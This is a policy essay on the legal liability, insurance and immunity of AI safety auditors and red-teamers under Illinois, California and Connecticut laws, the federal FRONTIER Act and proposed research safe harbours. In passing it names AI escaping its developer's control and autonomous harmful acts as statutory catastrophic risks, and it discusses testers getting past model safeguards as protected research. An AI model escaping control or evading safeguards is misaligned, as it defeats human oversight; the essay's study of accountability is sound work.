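### Illinois: compulsory audits, ordinary liability

Legislators had a chance to supply those rules in 2026. In early July, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first state law to require large AI developers to undergo independent audits.

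From January 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has published an adequate safety framework and is following it. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience with people who understand frontier model safety. The lead auditor must sign the report to certify the results.

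A developer that fails to arrange the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who does the job badly. It neither requires the auditor to carry insurance nor grants the auditor immunity.

The Act also gives injured people no new right to sue over violations, but it expressly preserves their rights and remedies under existing law. A person harmed after a careless audit would therefore bring an ordinary negligence claim, and could cite the Act's standard as evidence of how a careful auditor behaves. The auditor's report would help, because the developer must publish a redacted copy that describes the method and the information the auditor reviewed. The auditor's working papers may be harder to get. The Act exempts any that reach the state from public records requests, so the victim would have to demand them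 in the lawsuit.

The Act bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, but it does not define "financial interest". A developer's indemnity might count as one. Auditors who plan to rely on indemnities would want to know whether it does before 2028.

### California: the shield that disappeared

California's SB 813 has caused confusion because it began with a legal shield for developers. Such a shield weakens or blocks a victim's claim against the company that built the system, but it does not protect the auditor who certified it. The auditor may even be worse off, because victims who cannot sue a rich developer have more reason to sue the small firm that approved its product.

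The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), calls immunity in exchange for outside audits a "carrot" and ordinary liability a "stick". Successive drafts of SB 813, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), reduced the protection offered to developers. In the first AI version, certification by a state-approved private body was an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, so a certified developer could defeat a claim even if it had been careless. The next version gave certified developers only a presumption of reasonable care, which victims had to overcome to win.

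The bill stalled in 2025. Axios reported in *Bill spotlight* (2025) that Fathom, the organisation behind it, planned to bring it back the next year with a different kind of legal protection. Weil wrote in July 2026 that the bill had failed again. He was right that the legal shield had failed, but Governor Gavin Newsom signed a version of the bill without one on September 9.

Under the enacted text, an audit that follows a state-recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. The developer can show the jury its audit, and the victim can argue that the audit was poor or that the developer ignored it. This largely avoids Weil's main criticism of shields, that they encourage a developer to do only what earns the shield, even where other precautions would reduce the risk more cheaply.

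The law lets auditors apply for designation as independent verification organizations. By January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating them and procedures for suspending them over matters such as conflicts of interest or cybersecurity lapses. The law doesn't give these organizations immunity or require them to carry insurance. It does give auditors modest protection, because failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself make anyone liable, and a victim must still prove negligence in the usual way. The agency must consider a list of criteria "at a minimum", so it may be able to ask applicants for proof of insurance.

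Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, the same day. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering with the state (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit checks the controls a system needs to comply with state law, so a voluntary red-teaming exercise may fall outside the rule. Registered auditors must stay independent of the client, assign competent staff and follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist. The agency that keeps the register can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, after notice and a chance to fix the problem, and can refer the case to the attorney general.

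This law has no insurance, bond or immunity rule either, but it will make careless auditors easier to sue. Auditors must disclose any gaps in their evidence and access, sign a statement that they followed the law, and keep the documents behind their findings for at least ten years. A victim's lawyer could ask for all of these records. They would also help a careful auditor show that a developer had withheld something important.

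Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she sees the California laws as a first step towards more audits being required or expected. If she is right, more auditors will take on this liability before any state decides whether they must be able to pay for it.

### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut chose a smaller experiment, a verification pilot within a broad consumer protection bill, HB 5222. UConn's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026) lists the bill as Public Act 26-100. According to an analysis by the state's Office of Legislative Research (2026), the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five organisations, and a research institute will evaluate the results and make recommendations. Fathom, which welcomed the bill, describes the scheme as voluntary.

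According to Weil, certification under the pilot would partly protect a company in court. That protection again belongs to the certified company, and it does not settle what happens to the certifier if that company injures someone. An organisation needs to know this before deciding whether to become one of the five.

With only five auditing organisations, the pilot can't show how often audits miss serious dangers, but its evaluators could ask each auditor what insurance it was offered, at what price and with which exclusions. Other states could then judge whether an insurance requirement was practical.

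### The insurance that bail enforcers carry

Texas already requires insurance for people who do a bail enforcer's work. The state bars independent enforcers, but a bondsman may hire a licensed private investigator or security officer to make the arrest. Under the Texas Occupations Code, the company that employs them must carry general liability insurance of at least $100,000 per occurrence for bodily injury and property damage, $50,000 per occurrence for personal injury, and $200,000 in total. In insurance, "personal injury" covers wrongs such as false arrest and wrongful entry, which are common complaints after a mistaken raid.

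These are small sums. A policy at the Texas minimum would have covered, at best, the compensatory half of Shirley Gregg's $100,000 award. It might have paid nothing, because liability policies usually exclude injuries the insured intended, and most of Gregg's compensation was for assault.

The exclusion for deliberate harm could be a serious problem for red-teamers, who attack computers on purpose. If an authorised attack reaches the wrong server, the insurer may argue that the red-teamer intended the damage, and the red-teamer may reply that it meant to hit a different machine. A useful policy would have to cover authorised attacks that hit the wrong target, and a law that only required auditors to "carry liability insurance" would not guarantee such coverage.

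In states that leave the bail trade unregulated, a bounty hunter may have no insurance. The trade supports holding private contractors liable for the harm they do and shows that a trade can survive without immunity, but it is weaker evidence that victims get paid. A state that copied only the liability rule, without requiring insurance, would leave the same gap in coverage among AI auditors, many of which are small, specialised organisations.

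### Whether anyone will insure an AI auditor

The main practical objection is that insurers are trying to avoid AI risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader AI exclusion for professional liability and directors' cover. A clause like that removes a small part of an ordinary consultancy's protection, but it could remove nearly all of an AI auditor's, since almost every claim against the auditor will involve AI.

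The Verisk exclusions may matter less than they appear to. General liability insurance mainly covers bodily injury and damage to physical property, and the standard form already excludes lost electronic data, so it probably wouldn't have covered the shipping company's claim anyway. Red-teamers need professional or technology liability insurance, which covers mistakes in the service they sell. An exclusion in those policies would hurt them much more.

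An exclusion added after an audit is especially dangerous because professional liability policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, regardless of when the mistake happened. Suppose an auditor carelessly passes a model in 2028 and the victims sue in 2031. The claim falls under the 2031 policy, so if the insurer added an AI exclusion in 2030, the auditor has no cover for it despite having paid for cover in 2028. An insurance requirement should therefore make auditors keep their cover, or buy an extension, for several years after each audit.

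Some insurers are moving in the other direction. Weil reports that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, that underwriters at Lloyd's back policies for losses from chatbot errors, and that cyber insurers have extended their cover to security failures caused by AI. His examples mostly concern businesses that build, sell or use AI, so they are only indirect evidence about auditors. Still, an insurer that can estimate the losses from a faulty chatbot should be able to learn to insure its auditor.

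Skeptics reply that there are too few past claims to set a price. Weil answers that an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to take the risk, and can charge more when the evidence is thin. He points out that insurers covered satellite launches before there was any record of satellite losses, and sold cyber insurance while still collecting data on attacks. To set an auditor's premium, insurers could look at whether its tests touch live systems, how it isolates dangerous models and how much access its clients allow. A document review would cost little to insure, much less than an attack on a deployed agent with access to customers' accounts.

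Those new lines of insurance have a less reassuring record on large losses. Insurers kept selling cyber coverage through a surge of ransomware attacks around 2020 and 2021, but they raised prices sharply and demanded better security. Weil also cites nuclear power, where insurers formed pools to cover reactors that had never melted down. The pools offered $60 million per reactor. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress added $500 million in government indemnity and capped total liability at $560 million, so private insurers carried only a small share of the risk.

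Given these precedents, auditors will probably find cover for accidents during tests, at least up to several million dollars. Cover for wrongly approving a model that later causes a disaster is much less certain. An early insurance requirement could also make auditors scarcer. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois requirements to limit the pool of qualified auditors significantly in the short term (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Traditional auditors often lack expertise in AI safety, and safety researchers often lack experience with formal audits. If only a large accounting firm could get a $50 million policy, a minimum that high would favour accountants over the specialists who know how to test the models.

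The minimum insurance cover should depend on the type of audit. A state could require a few million dollars of cover for tests that touch live systems and less for a document review, and raise the amounts as insurers gain experience.

### A $1 billion loss

The size of possible losses is a harder problem than the availability of insurance. Suppose an auditor with $10 million in assets and a $10 million insurance policy carelessly approves a model that then contributes to a $1 billion loss, and a court orders the auditor to pay for all of it. The insurer pays $10 million, and the auditor pays its own $10 million and goes out of business. The victims receive $20 million from the two of them, or 2 percent of their loss. They may receive less, because many professional liability policies deduct legal costs from the policy limit.

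The limit also weakens the incentive to be careful. Suppose an extra month of testing costs $200,000 and reduces the chance of missing the danger from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The table shows how much the extra month saves on average, depending on the size of the loss.

| Size of the loss | Paid by insurer and auditor | Left unpaid | Average saving to insurer and auditor | Average saving to everyone |
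|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| $20 million | $20 million | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $100 million | $20 million | $80 million | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| $1 billion | $20 million | $980 million | $100,000 | $5 million |

For the $1 billion loss, the extra month of testing costs $200,000 and saves the public $5 million on average. But it saves the auditor and its insurer only $100,000 between them, so it isn't worth the money to them. The auditor's own share of that saving is $50,000, and it benefits from the insurer's share only if the insurer notices the extra testing and lowers the premium. Together they can lose at most $20 million, however large the disaster. Weil makes the same point about AI developers, whose largest potential harms far exceed what the companies are worth, and says that judgments above that value "deter nothing".

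The auditor will rarely be the only defendant. In many states a court would divide the blame, and the developer would probably bear most of it. But even a 10 percent share would leave the auditor owing $100 million, five times what it and its insurer could pay. The threat of losing clients or a licence adds some deterrence, although an auditor about to go bankrupt has little reason to fear losing its licence.

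With a larger policy of $100 million, the auditor and insurer would together have up to $110 million at stake. In the $1 billion case, the extra month would then save them $550,000 on average, enough to make it worth paying for. The insurer would have most of the money at stake, so it would have a strong reason to check how thoroughly the auditor tests. But an insurer would have to be willing to sell that policy, and no realistic amount of private insurance would cover the whole loss.

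Weil accepts that insurance cannot price the most extreme risks, and would keep public oversight for them. He argues that insurance still helps, because the precautions that prevent ordinary losses, such as secure test environments and close monitoring of agents, also make catastrophes less likely. This is convincing for harm caused by a test, since a red-teamer that isolates its network to avoid a $500,000 claim is also protected against a much worse escape. It is less convincing for dangers that an audit misses, because the checks that catch a common software fault may be useless for finding out whether a model can help design a weapon.

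Ordinary liability with compulsory insurance is therefore a good rule for most accidents during tests, where the auditor can prevent the loss and its insurer can pay for it. In a $1 billion disaster, making this auditor immune would reduce the victims' compensation by at most $20 million. The insurer would also lose its reason to ask how the auditor had tested the model.

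## The case for making licensed auditors immune

For disasters on that scale, the FRONTIER Act would stop victims from suing a licensed auditor at all, with one narrow exception.

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and the U.S. House of Representatives sent it to its energy and science committees. One sponsor, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted a September markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it. After an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, he also wanted to add rules on containing AI models, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). The bill was still in committee in September.

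The immunity would cover independent verification organizations (IVOs), which the Commerce Department would license. A developer would need an IVO if, over three years, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, estimates that roughly five companies meet these thresholds. The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The bill defines this risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it.

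### What supporters say

Supporters have explained why they want licensed verifiers but have said little about why those verifiers should be immune. Obernolte said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers "clear rules of the road".

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that technical standards written into a statute would soon be out of date, so he would rather have experts choose the tests and the government license the experts. He traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which private regulators compete to meet goals that the government sets. King expects verifiers to do good work because each will have a track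 record to protect, and because the Commerce Department can revoke the licence of any that does biased or shoddy work.

Fathom, the non-profit that promoted the verification model in California, makes much the same argument. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes".

Neither King nor Fathom mentions the immunity. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor, covers the IVOs' licensing, access to records and duty to report imminent danger, but not the immunity. The public therefore has no official explanation for it.

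### Reasons they could give

Several good reasons can still be inferred from the way the bill works, though its supporters have not made these arguments themselves.

The most practical argument for immunity is that it could encourage more auditors to apply for licences. The scheme cannot start until somebody applies, and few organisations are ready to do so. The technology trade group NetChoice, objecting to a similar audit requirement, wrote that "no credible or standardized ecosystem exists" for such audits. A specialist firm with 40 staff might reasonably refuse to assess a model with hundreds of millions of users if one mistake could bankrupt the firm. Even winning a lawsuit could cost it millions of dollars in legal fees.

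A supporter could also say that it is unfair to ruin an auditor over somebody else's product. The developer builds the model, decides when to release it and earns most of the money, while the IVO earns a fee. Unlike early drafts of California's SB 813, the FRONTIER Act shields the IVO and leaves the developer open to lawsuits. If one of them must be shielded, the IVO is the better choice, because the developer has more control over the danger and far more money to pay victims.

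Immunity could also encourage candour. When an IVO learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the bill gives it seven days to tell both Commerce and the developer. If the danger has already hurt people, that report could become the victims' best evidence against the IVO. An immune IVO can correct its finding without that worry. Aviation offers some support for this idea. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that people who promptly report a near miss almost always escape discipline, and credits such arrangements with helping to make commercial flying very safe.

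### What section 5(q) covers

Section 5(q) of the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would make an IVO immune if it held a licence when it assessed the model. The immunity covers "all claims for loss" that result from, or relate to, a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It applies under federal and state law, so it would block the negligence claims that most victims would otherwise bring.

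A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a very large loss in a single incident. The loss must be either death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage to property. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The model must also contribute in one of these ways:

- it gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
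- it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it escapes the control of its developer or user.

Because of the word "foreseeable", an IVO claiming the immunity after a disaster would have to argue that the danger was foreseeable, even though its own report had called the safeguards adequate. That admission would ordinarily hurt the IVO in a negligence case, but here it would help end the case. If the danger was unforeseeable, the immunity might not apply, but a negligence claim would probably fail anyway.

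The bill allows one exception. A person who suffers serious physical injury, or the representative of someone who dies, may sue in federal court if the IVO's "willful misconduct" caused the harm. The exception does not cover property damage.

Even these victims would face three obstacles. They would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" of most civil cases. They would lose if the IVO had acted consistently with its obligations under the section and with Commerce's regulations, guidelines and recommendations. And they could not demand the IVO's documents until it had had a chance to ask the judge to dismiss the case and, if it did ask, until the judge had ruled.

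The last rule could decide many cases, because victims would have to describe the misconduct convincingly before they could see the IVO's internal messages. Those messages would probably contain the evidence that it deliberately hid a danger. Victims could read the redacted public version of the assessment report, but a freedom of information request for the rest would fail, because the bill exempts the reports and supporting materials that Commerce receives.

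### A definition borrowed from vaccine law

The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 (the PREP Act). Congress passed that law to protect people who make, distribute and administer vaccines and other "covered countermeasures" in a public health emergency.

Under the PREP Act, a person commits wilful misconduct only if they act intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, know that they have no legal or factual justification, and disregard a known or obvious risk so great that the harm will very probably outweigh the benefit. A victim must prove all three elements. The Act defines this standard as stricter than any form of negligence or recklessness.

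Suppose an IVO skips half of its planned tests to save money, even though its staff warn that the model might help someone make a nerve agent. That is reckless, and the IVO may well know that it has no justification. But it would argue that its purpose was to save money, which is not wrongful in itself. If people died in an attack that used the model, that argument might defeat their families' lawsuits.

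The bill grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft with nearly the same immunity. The draft also required victims to plead each part of their case in detail, including how the misconduct related to the "covered countermeasure administered to or used by" the injured person. This borrowed wording makes sense for a vaccine but not for an AI audit. The sponsors dropped the pleading requirement before they introduced the bill.

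Courts have generally treated the PREP Act's immunity as a serious barrier to lawsuits. In *Parker v. St. Lawrence County Public Health Department* (2012), a New York appeals court threw out a mother's claims after a nurse vaccinated her daughter against swine flu at school without the mother's consent. Vermont's Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Politella v. Windham Southeast School District* (2024), after a school clinic mistakenly gave a six-year-old a Covid vaccine. Very few claims for wilful misconduct under the Act have succeeded, if any have.

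Victims have done better when they argued over the immunity's limits. In *Maglioli v. Alliance HC Holdings* (2021), the families of people who died of Covid in New Jersey nursing homes sued for negligence, and the homes tried to move the cases to federal court under the PREP Act. The Third Circuit sent the cases back because the Act's federal claim covers only wilful misconduct, and left the state courts to decide whether the homes were immune. In *Happel v. Guilford County Board of Education* (2025), North Carolina's Supreme Court let a family pursue state constitutional claims over an unwanted vaccination, although the Act blocked their claim for battery. Lawyers would probably argue in a similar way over whether an AI disaster counted as a catastrophic risk.

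The FRONTIER Act leaves out an important part of the vaccine law, a compensation fund. The PREP Act set up a federal fund for people whom a countermeasure seriously injures and for the families of those it kills. The fund has paid only a small share of the people who claimed over Covid countermeasures, but it does give them a way to seek compensation outside court. The PREP Act's immunity also depends on an official declaration that describes the health threat and sets a time limit, while an IVO's immunity would depend only on its licence.

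### How the immunity would work in practice

The table applies section 5(q) to different kinds of loss. It assumes that the IVO was licensed and had assessed the model, and that each of the two larger losses came from a single incident of a kind the bill covers.

| Loss | What the IVO did | Victims' claim against the IVO |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion of property, nobody hurt | Carelessly missed the danger | Blocked |
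| $2 billion of property, nobody hurt | Knew of the danger and hid it | Blocked |
| 60 people killed | Carelessly missed the danger | Blocked |
| 60 people killed | Knew of the danger and hid it | Allowed, if the families can prove wilful misconduct |
| $2 million of damage to an outside firm | Ran a careless test | Allowed under ordinary law |

The second row is the hardest to defend. An IVO could take a bribe, hide a danger it had found and still be immune from every claim by the people whose property the model destroyed. None of the inferred reasons for immunity supports this, because firms don't need protection for lying to enter the market, and such protection doesn't encourage candour. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2081* (2025), a bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would give some AI developers immunity, but not for recklessness or deliberate wrongdoing.

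The thresholds also produce the strange result that property owners can sue an IVO for negligence if it carelessly passes a model that destroys $900 million of property, but not if the same mistake destroys $1.1 billion. In the first case, the IVO might even argue that a catastrophic risk had "materialised" because the damage could easily have exceeded $1 billion. The bill does not specify whether a risk materialises when the actual loss falls short of the threshold.

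The outside firm in the last row keeps its claim because $2 million is far below the threshold. Most accidents during tests would also fall below it. But an IVO's test could release a model that then causes more than $1 billion of damage. The bill defines catastrophic risk by the *developer's* development, storage, use or deployment of the model, so the victims could argue that the IVO's own use falls outside the definition. The IVO would reply that the developer had built the model, and that the immunity extends to any claim "relating to" the risk. If the IVO won, it would be liable for a small accident it caused but not for an enormous one.

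### Auditors who would get no protection

Section 4(c) of the bill covers the annual compliance audits, which developers need once they have spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million in revenue over three years. A compliance auditor doesn't need a licence and has no immunity. If it carelessly misses a breach of the developer's safety framework and 60 people die as a result, their families can sue it for negligence.

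The June draft gave both jobs to IVOs, so it treated them alike. When the sponsors split the jobs, the immunity stayed with the IVOs. King compares compliance work to checking that a student has answered the essay question, while an IVO has to judge whether the arguments hold up. On that view, the compliance auditor has an easier task and needs less protection. But if fear of lawsuits would keep other auditors out of the market, it could keep compliance auditors out too, and more developers need them.

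The immunity covers all claims over a catastrophic risk from a model that the IVO assessed, not just claims about the assessment. A licensed IVO that also did the developer's compliance audit could therefore argue that the immunity extends to careless compliance work on the same model.

It is less clear whether red-teamers who work for an IVO would be immune. The bill lets an IVO subcontract part of an assessment and says that the subcontractor "shall stand in the place of" the IVO. Red-teamers would want that phrase to cover immunity, but it appears in a paragraph about obligations, and section 5(q) protects only licensed IVOs. A court could easily hold the small firm that ran the tests liable while finding the larger firm that hired it immune. Red-teamers would want Congress to settle this before they took the work.

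### Losing a licence instead of a lawsuit

The bill relies mainly on the threat of losing a licence to keep IVOs careful. This is tougher than a lawsuit in one respect, because Commerce must revoke the licence if it finds that models the IVO verified posed an unacceptable level of catastrophic risk, even if the IVO was not careless. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure occurred because the developer refused to carry it out. That gives an IVO a good reason to document the problems it finds.

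The strength of this threat depends on what the licence is worth. In the earlier example, an auditor can spend $200,000 on an extra month of testing to cut its chance of missing a danger from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. If an IVO that missed the danger were certain to lose its licence, the extra month would be worth paying for only if the licence were worth more than $40 million. An IVO that made $4 million a year in profit would need ten years to earn that much. If Commerce acted in only half of these cases, the licence would have to be worth more than $80 million.

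These figures are demanding, but liability is no better at deterring a small firm. The auditor and insurer in that example had only $20 million at stake, so the threat of losing a secure licence worth more than that would be a stronger deterrent than a lawsuit. A state can also combine the two threats, as in California, which will be able to suspend its verification organizations but has not made them immune.

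Commerce would have trouble overseeing the IVOs. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill provides no money for the new official, an under secretary who would serve at the Commerce Secretary's pleasure. The June draft would have charged IVOs fees to pay for their oversight, but the introduced bill dropped them. The commentary also criticizes the bill for giving the official no power to investigate incidents. That criticism is fair about developers' incident reports, but the official would have more power over IVOs, including the right to see their unredacted reports and supporting materials and to order a fresh assessment to check their findings.

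Proving that an IVO failed might still be difficult. Under the bill, a model is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a disaster would not by itself show that the assessment was wrong. Even after 60 deaths, an IVO could argue that the model had been worth releasing. Commerce might also hesitate to revoke an IVO's licence if only two or three IVOs existed and the largest developers were legally required to use one.

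The other safeguard is a ban on knowingly making a material misrepresentation or omission in a report. The bill sets no fine for an IVO that breaks this ban. The civil penalties in section 5, up to $1 million a day, apply to developers. An IVO could lose its licence, and its staff could face prosecution under the general federal law against lying to a government agency, but someone would have to discover the lie first. The introduced bill drops the June draft's protection for whistleblowers against retaliation, so an IVO employee who told Commerce that a manager had hidden a finding could lose their job.

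None of these penalties compensates the victims. Revoking the licence would not revive their claims either, because the immunity depends on whether the IVO was licensed when it made the assessment.

### Whether a licence makes the work the government's

Supporters could argue that an IVO does the government's work and should have some of the government's protection. American law already protects some contractors on that basis. In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a company building dikes in the Missouri River for the federal government washed away part of a landowner's property. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable. Dorsey's *Feb 25 Supreme Court Update* explains that a contractor is not liable for acts that the government lawfully "authorized and directed".

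The Court weakened this protection in *GEO Group v. Menocal*, decided in February 2026. GEO ran an immigration detention centre in Colorado, and detainees sued it over forced cleaning and work that paid a dollar a day. GEO said it was acting for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). According to Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case*, the trial court found that ICE had not explicitly required the disputed policies. GEO wanted to appeal before trial, as a defendant with immunity from suit usually can.

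All nine justices ruled against GEO. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable* (2026) reports that Justice Elena Kagan wrote that *Yearsley* "provides a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit". GEO can still use the defence, but may have to go through a trial first. Law360's *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation* (2026) suggests that the reasoning may also affect other protections for contractors, including qualified immunity.

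An IVO would struggle to use *Yearsley* because it would work under a contract with the developer and choose its own benchmarks and methods, subject to Commerce's approval and minimum requirements. Commerce would license it to assess models, which is very different from directing it to pass a particular one. The IVO would have a better argument if Commerce had ordered it to use a test that turned out to be faulty. Even then, *Yearsley* would give it less protection than section 5(q), which provides immunity from both suit and liability. Congress would be protecting a company that works for a developer more fully than the courts protect a contractor that follows the government's orders.

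A European case about ship safety is a closer match. In 2006 the ferry *Al-Salam Boccaccio '98* sank in the Red Sea, killing more than 1,000 people. It sailed under the flag of Panama, which had authorised RINA, an Italian company, to inspect and certify ships on its behalf. Survivors and relatives of the dead sued RINA in Genoa, arguing that its work on the ferry was to blame. RINA replied that it had acted for Panama and shared Panama's immunity from the Italian courts.

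The EU Court of Justice held that acting for a state does not give a company immunity of this kind unless the company exercised public powers (*LG and Others v Rina*, C-641/18, 2020). RINA worked for a fee under a private contract with the shipowner, and checked the ship against requirements that others had set. A ship could not sail without a certificate because the law required one, not because RINA had any power to command. The Court left the Genoa judges to confirm these points. Its ruling concerned whether they could hear the case, so the families still had to prove that RINA was at fault.

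An IVO looks much like RINA on these facts. The developer would hire it, and it could not stop a release by itself. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who alone could suspend the model. The IVO has a stronger claim to immunity in one respect, because it would help decide how much risk the public should accept in return for a model's benefits, which is usually a decision for governments. RINA checked a ship against fixed technical rules. But the IVO would still be giving an opinion, and Commerce would decide whether to act on it.

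### Applying the test for bail enforcers

Congress can create new immunities, so it doesn't have to follow the test that courts applied to prison guards and bail bondsmen. The test is still useful for checking whether there are good reasons to give licensed auditors immunity.

History offers little support for giving IVOs immunity. Private inspectors, like private jailers, have long faced lawsuits, and RINA's example shows that even an inspector acting with a state's authority may have to defend itself in court.

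A better argument for immunity is that fear of lawsuits could make auditors timid, but section 5(q) addresses only half of this problem. An auditor can be sued for passing a dangerous model or for raising a false alarm about a safe one. Suppose an IVO wrongly reports an imminent danger, Commerce suspends the model for 45 days and the developer loses $500 million. Section 5(q) seems to give the IVO no protection, because the developer's loss did not result from a catastrophe. The IVO might still be protected by a liability cap in its contract or a general legal privilege for reports to the government. But if Congress wants auditors to speak up, it should worry most about lawsuits over false alarms. As the bill stands, an IVO that is unsure about a model has less to fear in court from staying quiet than from reporting a danger.

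The need to recruit auditors is a clearer reason for immunity, at least for a few years. The first IVOs would have no agreed standards to follow and might find no insurer willing to cover them. Those problems should ease as the market grows. The June draft fit this argument better because its whole section on IVOs, including the immunity, would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. The introduced bill removed the expiry date.

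The risk of distracting public officials is modest. Victims might want to ask Commerce staff why they had approved an IVO's methods, but unlike Rialto's fire chief, who worked with Filarsky, those staff would not have carried out the assessment with the IVO.

### Objections to the immunity

Most published criticism of the bill concerns provisions other than immunity. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would override state laws at once, while the market for verifiers will take years to develop. Trahan's office names the Illinois audit law as one of the bill's targets. This criticism partly supports the case for immunity, because immunity could bring auditors into the market sooner and so shorten the gap between the override and a working market.

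A more direct objection comes from earlier work on California policy. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and Bullock (2025) warn that limiting ordinary liability is "a risky bet" while nobody knows how large AI risks are or which precautions work. They were discussing safe harbours in general, but the point applies with some force to section 5(q), because it would permanently remove liability for the largest losses, where the uncertainty is greatest.

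Supporters can reasonably reply that the bill leaves the developer's own liability in place and preserves state laws that apply to businesses generally. The families of 60 victims could therefore still sue a company with billions of dollars, and an IVO with $20 million in assets and insurance would add little to what they could recover. If the developer is solvent and a court holds it responsible for the whole loss, the IVO's immunity may cost the victims nothing.

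Victims would feel the effect of the IVO's immunity if the developer went bankrupt, or if a jury decided that the developer had reasonably relied on the IVO's approval. The developer could show that it had hired a federally licensed expert, given it full access and followed its advice. If the jury found that the IVO had been careless and the developer had not, nobody would have to pay the victims, because the IVO would be immune.

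When Congress limited claims over nuclear accidents and emergency vaccines, it also provided public money for people who were hurt. The FRONTIER Act could also compensate victims, through a fund paid for by a fee on very large developers. The Act could also deny immunity to an IVO that lies or acts recklessly, in cases of property loss as well as death.

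## The case for protecting testers who follow agreed rules

The FRONTIER Act's immunity would do little to protect an auditor whose client sues over an unwelcome finding. Brundage and colleagues think auditors may fear such suits from companies whose products or share price suffered after an honest report. That fear may lead auditors to turn down the riskiest systems, where an outside check is most useful.

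A middle option is to protect testers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules, either by statute or through a written promise from the developer. A tester who broke the rules would lose the protection, and testers could still be sued for careless work.

### What testers need protection from

Most of the legal risk that this protection would address comes from developers or prosecutors rather than injured strangers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, allows both criminal prosecution and private lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A tester who tricks a model into ignoring its safety training might break either law, although it is uncertain how far they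 apply to that kind of attack.

The developer's terms of service are a more common problem, because they usually ban the requests a tester needs to make, such as asking a model for hate speech or trying to get past its safeguards. A developer can sue over a breach or close the tester's account. Closing the account ends the research if the model runs only on the developer's servers.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work. Its terms included a warning that if a user's copyright infringement cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

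### How the proposal developed

Longpre and his co-authors, who included AI researchers and lawyers, asked developers to make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, would stop a developer from suing anyone who did research in good faith and followed its published rules. The developer would treat the research as authorised under the hacking law, give up any copyright claim over circumvention, and waive any terms of service that conflicted with the research. The second, a technical safe harbour, would protect researchers' accounts. A developer would have to let researchers appeal suspensions and could not block research merely because the results might embarrass it.

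In return, researchers would test only the systems the rules covered, report flaws promptly, and usually keep them confidential for up to 90 days. They would not destroy data or disrupt a service. If they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it, and delete their copies.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea in March 2024. OpenAI had already widened its existing safe harbour to include academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft, though the limits of the new wording were unclear. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief by several of the same researchers, reported that none of the seven developers they had assessed offered comprehensive protection.

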